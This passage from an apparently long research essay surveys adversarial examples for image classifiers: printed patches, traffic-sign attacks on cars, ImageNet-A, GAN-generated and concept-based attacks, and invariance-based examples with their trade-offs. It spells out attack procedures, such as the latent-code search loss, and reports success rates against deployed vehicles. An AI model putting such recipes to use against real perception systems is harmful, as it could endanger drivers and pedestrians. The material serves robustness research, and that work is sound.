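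The asymmetry does fit a later result. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested DiffSign, an attack that makes false signs appear. It reports 97% success on two commercial vehicles, with ten drives per scenario. The cars displayed a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" warning. Whether that is an error depends on what people see there. If they also see a speed limit sign, the attacker has put up a fake sign and the car has read it correctly.

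Field tests from 2026 mostly use other targets. *Beyond Crash* (2026) ran its physical test on a Donkey Car, a small model vehicle. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) describes placing printed patches on and around parked and moving vehicles and filming them from about 40 and 60 metres up. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) also studied patches seen from above, and found a success rate of 12.1% in simulation. Its physical test was too small to show whether printing had weakened the attack, since it could only put an upper bound of 13.3% on the real rate. The paper also warns that a patch covers part of the scene whatever its pattern, so a fair test needs to compare the patch with a plain object of the same size.

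Even a reliable attack on a detector may not affect how a car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that caused more than 70% of detections to fail had no effect on a full driving system, which also tracks objects over time and plans ahead.

### The same patch, printed and pasted

The toaster patch is a reason not to treat physical attacks as a separate kind of adversarial example, even though they require much extra work. Brown and colleagues pasted the patch into photographs with software, and they also printed it and put it on a table. The classifier makes the same mistake in both cases, but a separate "physical" kind would place the same pattern in two kinds.

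Printing can weaken a patch. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports that pasted patches lowered detectors' average confidence from 0.97 to 0.66, while printed versions lowered it only to 0.90. It attributes this to inaccurate printer colours and fluctuations in the camera's picture. By contrast, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that its patches kept their effect after printing. The difference between a pasted patch and a printed one is how much of the pattern reaches the model.

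Some cases are also hard to call either physical or digital. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) displays patches on a screen next to life-sized cardboard figures and films the scene. *Adversarial camera stickers* puts the pattern on the camera's lens, so the attacker alters neither the object nor the file. Alcorn and colleagues studied a change to the world but found their poses entirely in software. "Physical" therefore describes how an adversarial example is delivered better than it describes what kind it is.

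One could reply that the patch isn't a familiar adversarial example, however it gets into the picture, because the familiar kind depends on a small change and the patch is in plain sight. Counting only the number of changed pixels, as an L0 budget does, doesn't make the change small either. A patch covering a tenth of a 224 by 224 picture changes about 5,000 pixels, which is enough to paint over the banana and draw a toaster.

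This reply is correct, but it concerns the size of the change. It applies equally well to the pasted patch, but less well to the 3D-printed turtle, which Brown and colleagues describe as a subtle perturbation of a normal object. By that measure, the patch belongs with recoloured cars and warped digits, among the sensitivity-based examples in which people can see the change.

A photograph of a banana next to a sticker contains two things, but an ImageNet classifier can name only one. Brown and colleagues think the adversarial patch exploits this by being more conspicuous to the network than any real object. As a control, they pasted in a picture of a real toaster, which was much less effective. They also expected that a detector, which labels each item separately, would call the patch a toaster but still label the rest of the scene as before. If so, the classifier's error comes partly from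 having to give a single label to a picture of several objects.

The method test also counts against calling these attacks a new kind, because EOT becomes the ordinary targeted attack when T contains only the transformation that leaves the picture unchanged. There is less evidence from defences. Brown and colleagues argue that defences against small perturbations may not stop a patch, but they base this on other large perturbations of MNIST digits, not on a test with the patch itself. *PatchCleanser* (2021), which presents a defence with a mathematical guarantee against patches, discusses the printable toaster patch and a purely digital one as the same type of attack.

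The case for a separate cause is strongest for unusual poses. Alcorn and colleagues suggest that ImageNet photographs show objects mostly in common poses, so a network is seldom trained on views such as a bus from below. The classifier did far better on ball-shaped objects, which look similar from every side, and this supports their explanation. The failure on new objects after adversarial training also fits, since the training had still not included those objects upside down. Missing views explain the errors at 8 degrees less well, and Alcorn and colleagues' second hypothesis is that networks may be fragile even close to familiar poses. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, places pose attacks on the boundary between adversarial robustness and the more general problem of inputs unlike the training data. Alcorn and colleagues also found misclassified poses in internet photographs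 that nobody had designed to fool a classifier.

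## Adversarial inputs with no original image

Some unaltered photographs fool a classifier. An attacker can collect these photographs or use an image generator to make new pictures that the classifier gets wrong. Neither kind of input has the correctly labelled original that the standard formula requires. Fazlija and colleagues' proposed definition of unrestricted adversarial examples also starts from an original picture, so it excludes these inputs.

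Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, offer a definition that needs no original. Let o(x) be the oracle's answer for an image x, and let O be the set of images that the oracle can label. An unrestricted adversarial example is then any x in O for which

f(x) ≠ o(x).

This is the error-region definition without the budget. It includes every familiar adversarial example and every ordinary mistake, but leaves out generated images that nobody can recognise, because the oracle has no label for them.

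Attackers have far more freedom when there is no limit on the size of the change. Song and colleagues give the example of someone who replaces a stop sign with a new one made to fool a car. Drivers must still read the new sign as a stop sign, but it can be smaller and use a different font, which no small change to the old sign would produce.

### Photographs that someone finds

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2019) built a test set called ImageNet-A from unmodified photographs. They collected pictures of 200 ImageNet classes from the internet and discarded those that a ResNet-50 labelled correctly. Further filtering left 7,500 images. DenseNet-121, a different network, labelled about 2% of them correctly.

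Later models do much better. OpenAI's CLIP (2021), which was trained on captioned pictures, labelled 77.1% of ImageNet-A correctly, compared with 2.7% for a ResNet-101 that was equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Google's CoCa reached 90.2% a year later. Most of these photographs were therefore hard only for earlier classifiers.

An attacker can use ordinary inputs instead of a special collection. In the "test set attack" described by Gilmer and colleagues, the attacker submits an ordinary input and hopes that the model gets it wrong. Every defence they surveyed is vulnerable because it makes some errors on ordinary test data. Many defences also raise the ordinary error rate, which makes the attack easier. The best defended ImageNet model in Bunzel's comparison mislabels 21.2% of ordinary test photographs, against 9.0% for the best undefended one. Someone who submits ten random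 photographs has about a 91% chance of getting at least one error from the defended model and a 61% chance from the undefended one.

People with no training in machine learning already do something similar. Gilmer and colleagues searched Twitter for pictures that had fooled "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. The pictures included a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume.

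Whether the picture of the traffic cone was adversarial before anyone tried it on the app depends on the definition. It was adversarial under the definition by Song and colleagues, because the app's answer was wrong, regardless of who took the picture or why. It probably wasn't under OpenAI's definition, because nobody had designed it to cause a mistake. The same file would become adversarial under Gilmer and colleagues' definition when an attacker submits it.

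The last view fits security best, but it makes "adversarial" depend on how someone uses a photograph. An invisible perturbation is different because its pattern comes from a search for the model's errors. Hendrycks and colleagues also searched for errors when they built ImageNet-A, using ResNet-50 to filter photographs. Against that network, at least, selecting inputs served the same purpose as designing them does in other attacks. For DenseNet-121, ImageNet-A is a very hard test set selected using a different model.

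### Pictures made by searching a generator

Song and colleagues generated pictures instead of looking for suitable photographs. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to make pictures that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Their generator g takes a label y and a list of random numbers z, called the latent code, and produces a picture of class y. An auxiliary classifier c helps keep the picture in the right class.

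To make a picture that people read as a 3 and the target classifier reads as an 8, the attacker proceeds like this:

1. Draw a random latent code z⁰ and set z = z⁰.
2. Generate the picture g(z, 3).
3. Compute the loss

   −log f(8 | g(z, 3)) + λ₁ · (1/m) Σᵢ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) − λ₂ · log c(3 | g(z, 3)),

   where m is the number of latent numbers, and f( · | · ) and c( · | · ) are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to a label.
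4. Adjust z to lower the loss, and repeat from step 2.

The first term rewards fooling the target, and the last rewards pictures that the auxiliary classifier still classifies as a 3. The middle term penalizes any latent number that moves more than ε from its starting value. Without this penalty, the search might end at the same picture every time.

The attack therefore starts from a picture, g(z⁰, 3), although nobody photographed it and no dataset contains it. The result may not keep that picture's label. *AT-GAN* (2019), which presents a competing generator, points out that the auxiliary classifier can't guarantee a realistic picture, so people need to check the attack's output.

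Song and colleagues showed each picture to five online workers, who could choose a label or "N/A", and took the majority vote. The votes matched the known labels for 99.6% of ordinary MNIST digits. The table compares their results with those of small-perturbation attacks. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and the CelebA task is to label faces as male or female. The two certified defences have a mathematical proof of an upper limit on how often any L∞ perturbation of up to 0.1 can succeed.

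| Classifier | Success of small perturbations | Generated pictures that people gave the intended label |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first certified defence | At most 35.0% | 86.6% |
| MNIST, second certified defence | At most 5.8% | 88.8% |
| MNIST, Mądry's adversarially trained network | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| SVHN, adversarially trained | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| CelebA, adversarially trained | 20.5% | 91.1% |

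The first column gives the share of test images on which an attack succeeds or could succeed, while the second gives the share of pictures that people accepted among those that had already fooled the classifier. The second column therefore leaves out failed searches. Acceptance also varied widely between digits. Against the first certified defence, workers accepted 96.8% of the intended 8s but only 48.3% of the intended 1s. Still, the attack produced thousands of readable digits that these classifiers got wrong. The proofs remain valid because they concern small changes to given images.

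When people saw a generated picture beside a real digit, they picked out the generated one 76.8% of the time if it was made to attack the first certified defence. PGD needed a budget of 0.31 to succeed about as often against that defence, and people spotted its pictures 92.9% of the time.

Other classifiers could label most of these digits correctly. Song and colleagues took the pictures that had fooled Mądry's network and that people had accepted, and tested them on a network with the same architecture but no adversarial training. It labelled 95.1% correctly, compared with 99.5% of ordinary digits, so its error rate was about ten times higher on the adversarial pictures. By contrast, the ImageNet-A photographs were selected with one network, and another misclassified almost all of them.

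### From one photograph to a concept

Song and colleagues generate images that can show any member of a class. An attacker may need images of a specific object, such as a knife he wants to sell on a website that bans knives. He doesn't care about the background or the camera angle, but buyers must recognise the knife.

Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, describe an attack that suits this seller. It uses the same product of victim and distance distributions as AdvPP, but replaces the original photograph with a set of pictures of the same object, C:

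p_adv(x′) ∝ p_vic(x′) · p_dis(x′ | C).

The distance distribution now covers the object in many poses and places, so it can overlap more with the victim distribution. Suppose pictures varied along a single line, the original sat at 0, and the classifier gave the wrong label to everything beyond 3. A bell curve centered at 0 with a standard deviation of 1 puts about 0.13% of its probability beyond 3, while one with a standard deviation of 2 puts 6.7% there. Sampling from the wider curve therefore produces a misclassified picture about fifty times as often. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that spreading out the distance distribution brings it closer to the victim distribution.

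For each of 26 objects, such as a particular corgi, the attack started from five or six photographs and generated 30 more images with varied poses and backgrounds. It then fine-tuned a diffusion model on the object and used the model to target 30 wrong ImageNet labels, for a total of 780 attempts. With one picture per attempt, 81.4% fooled a ResNet-50 into giving the chosen label, compared with 26.0% for a version that learned from only one photograph. Choosing the best of ten pictures raised these rates to 97.8% and 59.2%.

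Five annotators judged whether each picture showed the same item as the original. Agreement was 96.5% when the researchers selected the pictures that fooled the classifier least strongly, 88.1% when they selected those that fooled it most strongly, and 80.4% for the single-photograph version. More freedom therefore made the pictures both more effective and more recognisable, contrary to what one would expect from a pixel budget.

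The annotators didn't say whether the picture also contained something from the wrong class. They could recognize the same corgi in a picture that also showed a coffee mug, but "coffee mug" would then be a defensible label. The transfer results suggest that this was rare. No other classifier in the ResNet-50 experiment gave the target label to more than 2.82% of the pictures, and more of them should have given that label if the object was visible. Zhang and colleagues observe that attacks with high transfer often add features of the target class to the picture.

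An attacker can also work without any photographs. In *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) start from a written instruction such as "Realistic image of boat, specifically, canoe". Partway through a diffusion model's denoising, their method takes a few large steps to estimate the finished picture, runs a classifier on that estimate, and adjusts the noisy image to make the classifier more likely to misclassify the picture. It then resumes normal denoising.

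The method also generates an unattacked image from the same noise and limits how much the two images can differ. Hu and colleagues count an attack as successful only when the classifier labels the unattacked image correctly and the attacked one incorrectly. In a stricter test, the wrong label also had to fall outside the correct label's broader category, so calling a great white shark a tiger shark wouldn't count. When they attacked ResNet-50 directly, the average success rate across six classifiers was 62.0% on the ordinary test and 47.9% on the stricter one.

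They extended the method to 3D objects by rendering each object from random camera positions during the search, as EOT does. They report a 92.2% success rate against a ResNet-50 classifying the object as it rotates. But that rate counts only the objects the network classified correctly before the attack, which were 21.5% of the total. The attack therefore turned a correct answer into a wrong one for about a fifth of all the objects. The main experiments also used automatic measures of similarity, which can't show whether a person would recognise the object.

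### A contest with no budget

When the attacker may submit anything, people have to judge what every input shows. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest that relies on such judgments. Defenders would submit models that answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and attackers would receive the full code and weights. An attacker would win by finding one unmistakable picture of a bird that the model labelled a bicycle, or the reverse.

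Under the rules, a picture "unmistakably" showed one of the two things only if at least three people agreed that it definitely contained that thing and definitely not the other. The object had to fill at least half the picture, with no part cut off or hidden, and it couldn't be a toy or a drawing. These rules exclude the pictures people disagree about, which make other unrestricted attacks hard to score, but they also exclude many pictures that a working system would have to handle.

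A model could abstain on any attack, but it had to label at least 80% of a private set of clean pictures correctly. The first defence to survive 90 days of attacks would win half of the prize money. Brown and colleagues also planned a warm-up with three fixed attacks. They showed that a good score on it would be weak evidence of robustness, because a trivial defence that added random noise to the picture and rounded the model's output to 0 or 1 stopped two of the three.

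The paper published the rules before the main contest opened, while still asking for comments, so it sets a standard but reports no winner. The standard does not distinguish adversarial examples from ordinary errors. A model that confidently mislabels one clear photograph in 10,000 would do very well on a normal test, but an attacker could run it privately on a large collection of photographs and submit the one it gets wrong.

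### Ordinary errors and errors on demand

Many of these inputs lie outside every small budget, but that isn't enough to make them a new kind by the definition test. The condition f(x) ≠ o(x) also covers the familiar kind, and Song and colleagues call their definition a strict generalisation. It adds all the other mistakes a model can make, without specifying what those mistakes have in common.

The action space is clearly different, because the attacker chooses the whole input instead of perturbing an existing one. Real attackers do this. For example, Gilmer and colleagues show an advertising image that a spammer composed from scratch to get past a filter.

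The method is less new. Song and colleagues show that if the generator only looks up test images, and the attacker is allowed to add a little noise to its output, their attack becomes much like FGSM or PGD. The concept-based attack becomes the single-photograph attack when the set C contains one picture. Adding pictures to C turns it back into the concept-based attack, but no particular number of pictures marks the start of a new kind.

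Defences against small perturbations don't cover generated pictures, but they often don't cover perturbations in other Lp norms either. Song and colleagues give two reasons why generated pictures fool classifiers, and both also apply to small perturbations. The first is that if the classifier's score is roughly linear in the latent code, many small changes to the code add up, just as small changes to pixels do. The second is covariate shift, meaning that the inputs come from a different distribution than the training data.

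It is harder to separate any of these inputs from ordinary generalisation error, which is a model's failure on new data. The image alone is not enough to tell them apart, because a search and a person's handwriting can produce the same misread digit.

The error rate doesn't separate them either. Gilmer and colleagues cite an artificial dataset on which a model erred on fewer than one random input in 100 million, yet an adversary could reliably find errors. They expect a classifier to be easier to attack if it is wrong over a larger volume of possible inputs. Goodfellow, a co-author, disagrees in a passage of his own, arguing that the volume of errors is usually irrelevant and that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. FGSM tries a single point near each image, which has no volume, and for most undefended models that point is very likely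 an error.

Goodfellow's criteria are more useful here, because they separate a model that fails occasionally from one that an attacker can make fail at will. They also group the candidates differently than the presence or absence of an original image does. ImageNet-A gave anyone who downloaded it a supply of images that caused errors in many classifiers of 2019. The digits made by Song and colleagues reliably cause errors in one network but seldom in others, and the same is true of the concept-based pictures.

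These criteria measure how an attacker obtains an error, which depends on the search and the model. A generated digit that fools a network usually began as one that the network classified correctly, so it is best described as a sensitivity-based example whose original nobody kept. A photograph in ImageNet-A causes an ordinary error, which becomes an attack when someone submits the photograph on purpose.

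## Changes to the right answer that the model ignores

In an invariance-based adversarial example, an attacker alters the input in a way that changes the right answer but not the model's. For example, the attacker might redraw a 3 until people read it as a 5, while the model still classifies it as a 3.

### New content, same scores

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built a classifier that can run backwards. An ordinary network discards information as it turns 150,528 pixel values into 1,000 class scores, so nobody can recover the picture from the scores. Their network outputs as many numbers as it takes in, and each output corresponds to only one picture. To classify a picture, the network uses one of these numbers per class as a score and ignores the rest. Its error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, similar to 28.7% for VGG19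 and 30.4% for ResNet-18.

The attack mixes two pictures, say a dog and a ship:

1. Run the dog through the network and keep its class scores.
2. Run the ship through the network and keep all the other numbers.
3. Join the two lists and run the network backwards to get a new picture.

The new picture has exactly the same scores as the dog picture for all 1,000 classes, so the classifier labels it a dog with the same confidence. But it looks like the ship, because most of what people recognise in a picture is in the numbers that the classifier does not use.

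To check that this wasn't peculiar to reversible networks, Jacobsen and colleagues also attacked an ordinary ResNet-152. They followed the gradient to change one picture until its scores nearly matched another's, and again the two pictures showed different things. For both networks, they give example pictures but no measured success rate.

They blame cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Let s be the scores and n the ignored numbers. The information that a picture x carries about its label y splits into two parts:

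I(y; x) = I(y; s) + I(y; n | s).

The scores contain some information about a picture's label, and the ignored numbers may contain more that the scores lack. Training increases only the information in the scores. Suppose every picture contains two clues, either of which identifies the label. Once the scores capture one clue, the loss can fall no further, so training doesn't push the network to use the other. An attacker can then alter the unused clue, which changes what people see but not the scores.

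In a variant of MNIST, researchers added one pixel to the left edge of every training digit, whose position indicated the label. A ResNet trained on these digits learned to use the pixel and largely ignored the digit. It made no training errors, but it misclassified 73.8% of test digits that lacked the pixel.

Their remedy is to train a second classifier to guess the label from the ignored numbers, while training the network to make those guesses fail. This pushes the information about the label into the scores. This training lowered their reversible network's error on digits without the pixel from 57.1% to 34.7%. Afterward, swapping the ignored numbers between two digits changed the handwriting but not the digit people saw. The original training loss is therefore probably part of the cause, although the remaining errors show that the network still relies too much on that pixel.

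### The three conditions

The 2018 definition sets no limit on how much the picture may change. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that this makes the attack trivial. To attack an 8, someone could pick any other digit that the model misreads as an 8 and call it the altered version. Their own definition starts from a picture x that the model f labels correctly. A new picture x\* is an invariance-based adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

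1. f(x\*) = f(x), so the model's answer stays the same.
2. O(x\*) ≠ O(x) and O(x\*) ≠ ⊥, so the oracle O gives the new picture a different label, and that label is valid.
3. ‖x\* − x‖ ≤ ε, so the change stays within the budget.

The symbol ⊥ means "no valid label". Scribbling over a 3 until nobody can read it therefore doesn't count.

Because of the third condition, these examples conflict with standard defences, which are designed to keep the model's answer the same for every change within the budget.

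### Why one budget can't prevent both failures

Tramèr and colleagues argue that training a model to resist Lp perturbations can't protect it from both sensitivity-based and invariance-based examples. Their argument has three premises.

1. Pixel distance and human judgement disagree. They would agree, or be "aligned", if every picture were closer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of another class. But one of the MNIST digits in the paper changes from a 3 to a 5 when only 20 of its 784 pixels change. Moving the same 3 slightly to one side can change more pixels than that, and it remains a 3.
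2. For each picture, some change is the smallest that gives it another valid label. Call the size of that change ε\*. For this 3, measured in L0, ε\* is at most 20.
3. Because of the disagreement, some harmless changes are larger than ε\*.

If the adversarial training budget ε is smaller than ε\*, the shifted 3 lies outside the budget, so training doesn't require the model to label it correctly, and the model may be too sensitive. If ε is larger than ε\*, the 5 lies inside the budget, so a model that is robust throughout the budget has to label it a 3, which makes the model too invariant.

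A large budget guarantees an error if training succeeds, while a small budget only permits the model to be too sensitive. The model might still be robust to larger harmless changes for some other reason. No single budget suits every picture, because some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others, as Jacobsen and colleagues found in 2019.

An extreme case is a classifier that labels every image "3". No perturbation can change its output, so it is perfectly robust in the usual sense, but it is wrong about every other digit. A more realistic example is a classifier that turns each pixel black or white before classifying the image. If the cut-off is 0.5, raising a blank pixel to 0.45 has no effect on the model, but people can see a stroke drawn at 0.45. An attacker can use such strokes to turn a 1 into a 4, and the classifier will erase them and label the image "1".

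Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance perfectly aligned with human judgement, the obvious replacement for the Lp norm, is as hard as the classification task itself. Someone who had such a distance could classify digits perfectly by taking one labelled example of each and giving any new picture the label of the nearest example. If the picture showed a 7, alignment would guarantee that the example of a 7 was closer than the other nine. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier could define an aligned distance as 0 between pictures with the same label and 1 between pictures with different labels.

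Therefore, nobody can find the perfect distance first and then use it to train the classifier. But the proof doesn't rule out an imperfect distance that matches human judgment more often than L∞ does, which would reduce the trade-off.

### Redrawing digits within the budget

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST because it was the only image collection on which researchers had made networks robust to large perturbations. For the L0 attack, they altered each digit as follows:

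1. Take a test digit, such as an 8, and all the training digits with other labels.
2. Rotate these training digits by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to 6 pixels, and slant and resize them. Find the version that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels.
3. Sort the differing pixels into clusters, and copy various combinations of clusters onto the 8.
4. Use an image generator to score how plausible each result is as a digit, and use the scores to choose one.

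The successful examples changed about 26 pixels on average. For the L∞ attack, the researchers moved every pixel by up to 0.3 or 0.4 towards its value in a chosen digit of another class. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. None of these methods used a classifier. The researchers aimed to change people's answers, and tested the models afterwards.

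Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of viewers agreed on a label other than the original.

| Attack | Automated: label changed | By hand: label changed |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 55% | – |
| L∞, budget 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L∞, budget 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The L0 figure may be slightly too high. Tramèr and colleagues report 55 digits with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without agreement, which adds up to 107 when there were only 100 digits. Jacobsen and colleagues, describing the experiment in 2019, gave 48 digits with a new label instead of 55, which brings the total to 100. Perhaps the 55 includes digits for which the new label got the most votes but less than 70% of them.

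The gap between 37% and 88% shows that the automated search misses many changes. At a budget of 0.4, a person can fade an old stroke from 1 to 0.6 and draw a new one at 0.4, which is often enough to turn one digit into another.

The next table shows how often five networks gave the new label to digits that the automated attacks had successfully changed.

| Network | L0 | L∞, 0.3 | L∞, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
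| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Designed to resist L0 changes | 38% | 19% | 27% |
| Binary-ABS, which reads digits in pure black and white | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ budget 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, L2 budget 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

All the defended networks did worse than the undefended one. But the middle column is based on only 21 digits, and the undefended network in the 2019 account got every L∞ example wrong. Some of the changes also exceeded what a given defence was designed to resist.

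A second experiment gives better evidence that adversarial training itself contributes to the problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks with L∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4, and those trained with larger budgets matched people's labels for the redrawn digits less often. The damage extended beyond the training budget, as a network trained at 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on digits redrawn with budgets of 0.3 and 0.4. The usual kind of robustness doesn't extend this way, and a network trained at 0.3 had 92% robust accuracy at that budget but only 7% at 0.4.

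They also tested a network with a certified defence, meaning a proof that its accuracy on the MNIST test set is at least 87% under any L∞ perturbation of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated examples at that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction says 60%). On the 50 hand-made examples, it matched people's labels 12% of the time, close to the rate for random guessing among ten digits. The proof is still correct, but it guarantees that the network keeps giving the original label, which people no longer consider right for many of these pictures.

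### Features that are too robust

A network can learn to call some redrawn 5s "3" and still read ordinary 5s well. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the data. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so even an endless supply of them might not include the redrawn ones. Training would then never penalize the network for misreading them.

The data must also contain what they call overly robust features, which predict the label and survive large perturbations, but which people don't use to decide it. One example is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. In MNIST, this number helps identify 8s, and because the pixels are nearly black or white, changing them by 0.4 can't alter it. In handwriting generally, it is presumably a poor guide to whether a digit is an 8. These features are the counterpart of non-robust features, which small perturbations can reverse.

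An invented task makes the problem exact. Each input has a number x₁, which is either 0.5 or −0.5, and the right answer is its sign. It also has a number x₂, which is either 1 or −1. In the world at large, x₂ is nearly useless and matches the right answer only about half the time. But people who assemble a dataset tend to leave out unusual cases, and in the cleaned data x₂ matches the right answer with probability

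½ · (1 + 1/(1 + α)),

where α is a small number. If α is 0.1, the two match about 95% of the time.

A model that uses only x₂ is therefore right about 95% of the time. No shift of up to 0.99 can change its output, since 1 − 0.99 is still positive. But an attacker with the same budget can move x₁ from 0.5 to −0.49, which changes the right answer to "negative" while the model still outputs "positive". The attacker can do this to every input that the model got right.

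A model that reads x₁ would be right before and after the attack. But with a budget of 0.99, a benchmark that copies the original label would count the model's new answer as a failure and score it at 0%, while a model that reads x₂ would score about 95%. At this budget, adversarial training rewards a model for reading x₂, which is the wrong number.

If the designer knows that x₂ doesn't matter, randomising it during training forces the model to use x₁. Tramèr and colleagues tried something similar on MNIST by rotating and shifting the training digits before attacking them. The resulting networks agreed with people more often about redrawn digits, but those trained with large budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

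### Whether this is only about MNIST

An L∞ budget of 0.4 lets each pixel change by up to 102 of 255 brightness levels, nearly 13 times the usual budget on CIFAR-10. One could object that these results only show what happens with an unreasonably large budget and unusually simple pictures.

Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in one ImageNet photograph, a change of 19 in L2 distance, and a hermit crab with a strawberry in another, a change of 22. Random noise of the same size left the original objects recognisable. A model that kept the label "goldfinch" under every change of that size would also give it to the photograph of the pineapple. They expect the same problem in any image collection with small objects, since covering a small object takes only a small L2 change.

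This shows that L2 distance doesn't match human judgement on ImageNet, but it doesn't show that any existing network makes the resulting mistake. The pineapple is a change of about three times the usual L2 budget for ImageNet.

The evidence from CIFAR-10 is stronger because the attacks use the standard perturbation budget of 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that reached 73.71% robust accuracy against AutoAttack at this budget, a record at the time. Three people and GPT-4 then labelled the attacked versions of the 2,629 test pictures that the network got wrong under attack, and marked each answer as high or low confidence.

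The researchers counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 pictures were invalid, about 7% of the whole test set. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people gave the same wrong label as the network. The researchers describe these pictures as clearly showing the wrong class. The others showed no clear object.

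If the three people tested could correctly label every attacked picture that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full test set would be about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues separately extrapolated from many training runs that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, however large the networks and datasets became. The match is suggestive, but all three people were members of the research team. Some of the original pictures were probably also hard to label, though all three people did much worse on the attacked versions.

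Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reports a similar result on CIFAR-100, also at 8/255. He attacked a defence he had helped to design and showed two of the successfully attacked images to a lecture audience. The model's answer had changed from "house" to "road" for one and from "sea" to "mountain" for the other. Most of the audience, choosing from a short list of labels, also picked the new answers. Two images selected by one of the defence's designers are only anecdotal evidence, but they support the same conclusion.

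These roughly 280 CIFAR pictures (39% of 727) show that the standard budget can contain pictures of another class. They are not invariance-based examples, because the model's answer to each attacked picture differed from the original label. But a network with a perfect score on the CIFAR-10 benchmark would have to give all of them their original labels, which would make them invariance-based examples. Current networks are far from a perfect score, so the trade-off on CIFAR-10 mostly limits future progress, whereas on MNIST it has already produced errors.

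### Holding these examples to the five tests

Invariance-based examples pass the definition test more clearly than any candidate so far, because the right answer changes and the model's answer doesn't. But the definition describes a pair of pictures, the original and the altered one, so it can't be applied to the altered picture alone. Suppose the model classifies a 5 as a 3. As Jacobsen and colleagues pointed out in 2018, the picture is an invariance-based example if the attacker made it from a 3, but a sensitivity-based example if the attacker made it from another 5 that the model had classified correctly.

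The action space isn't new, since the attacker changes pixels within an ordinary Lp budget.

The method test gives a mixed result. Without a budget, the old algorithm is enough. Much like a familiar targeted attack, the attack on ResNet-152 follows the gradient until a picture's scores match those of another picture. With a budget, the attacker has to find a small change that alters people's answers, but can't compute a gradient for those answers. Changing a sign or a bound in PGD doesn't solve this, so Tramèr and colleagues borrowed strokes from other digits or drew them by hand. An adversarially trained network could perhaps stand in for people, since attacks on such networks sometimes produce pictures that people also read as the new class.

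The defence test provides the best evidence that these examples are a separate kind. Robustness to L∞ attacks often fails to protect a network against colour changes or rotations, but on MNIST it made networks more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended ones. Still, adversarial training doesn't always move a network away from human judgement. Reznik and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in which people tended to side with an adversarially trained network over an ordinary one on pictures designed to make the two disagree.

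The conflict seems avoidable. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports relatively high robustness to both perturbation-based and invariance-based examples when a network trains on them at the same time, but recommends against training on one after the other. The experiments used labels from people because the algorithm from earlier work doesn't determine the labels correctly. That fits the results of Tramèr and colleagues, whose automated L∞ attacks changed people's answers less than half the time. Part of the conflict may therefore come from keeping the original label on pictures after the correct label has changed.

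The evidence about cause is harder to interpret. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose an explanation for the familiar kind of adversarial example that might also cover this kind. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network assigned it to a class with more than 90% confidence. They repeated this many times and measured how many independent directions the resulting pictures varied in. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the pictures varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, whereas real photographs of one class vary in only about 10 to 20.

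On this account, the pictures that a network calls "cat" nearly fill the space of possible pictures, so a small perturbation can turn any photograph into one of them. Such a large set must also include many pictures that people wouldn't call cats, and some of those could be invariance-based examples. But Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks and found that these sets were smaller in the more robust ones. If the size of the sets caused both failures, adversarial training should reduce both, but on MNIST it made networks more vulnerable to invariance-based examples.

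The two results may concern changes of different sizes. The content swaps of 2018 could turn a picture into anything, and Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that adversarially trained networks are harder to attack in that way. For changes within the size limit used in training, these networks are easier to attack, because they were trained to keep their answer. Large changes may therefore exploit the same weakness as familiar adversarial examples, while small ones exploit an error in the training labels. But mislabelled training pictures can't explain every failure on small changes, since the undefended network never trained on attacked digits and still got between 20% and 67% of the redrawn ones wrong.

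## Images that people cannot read and the model still labels

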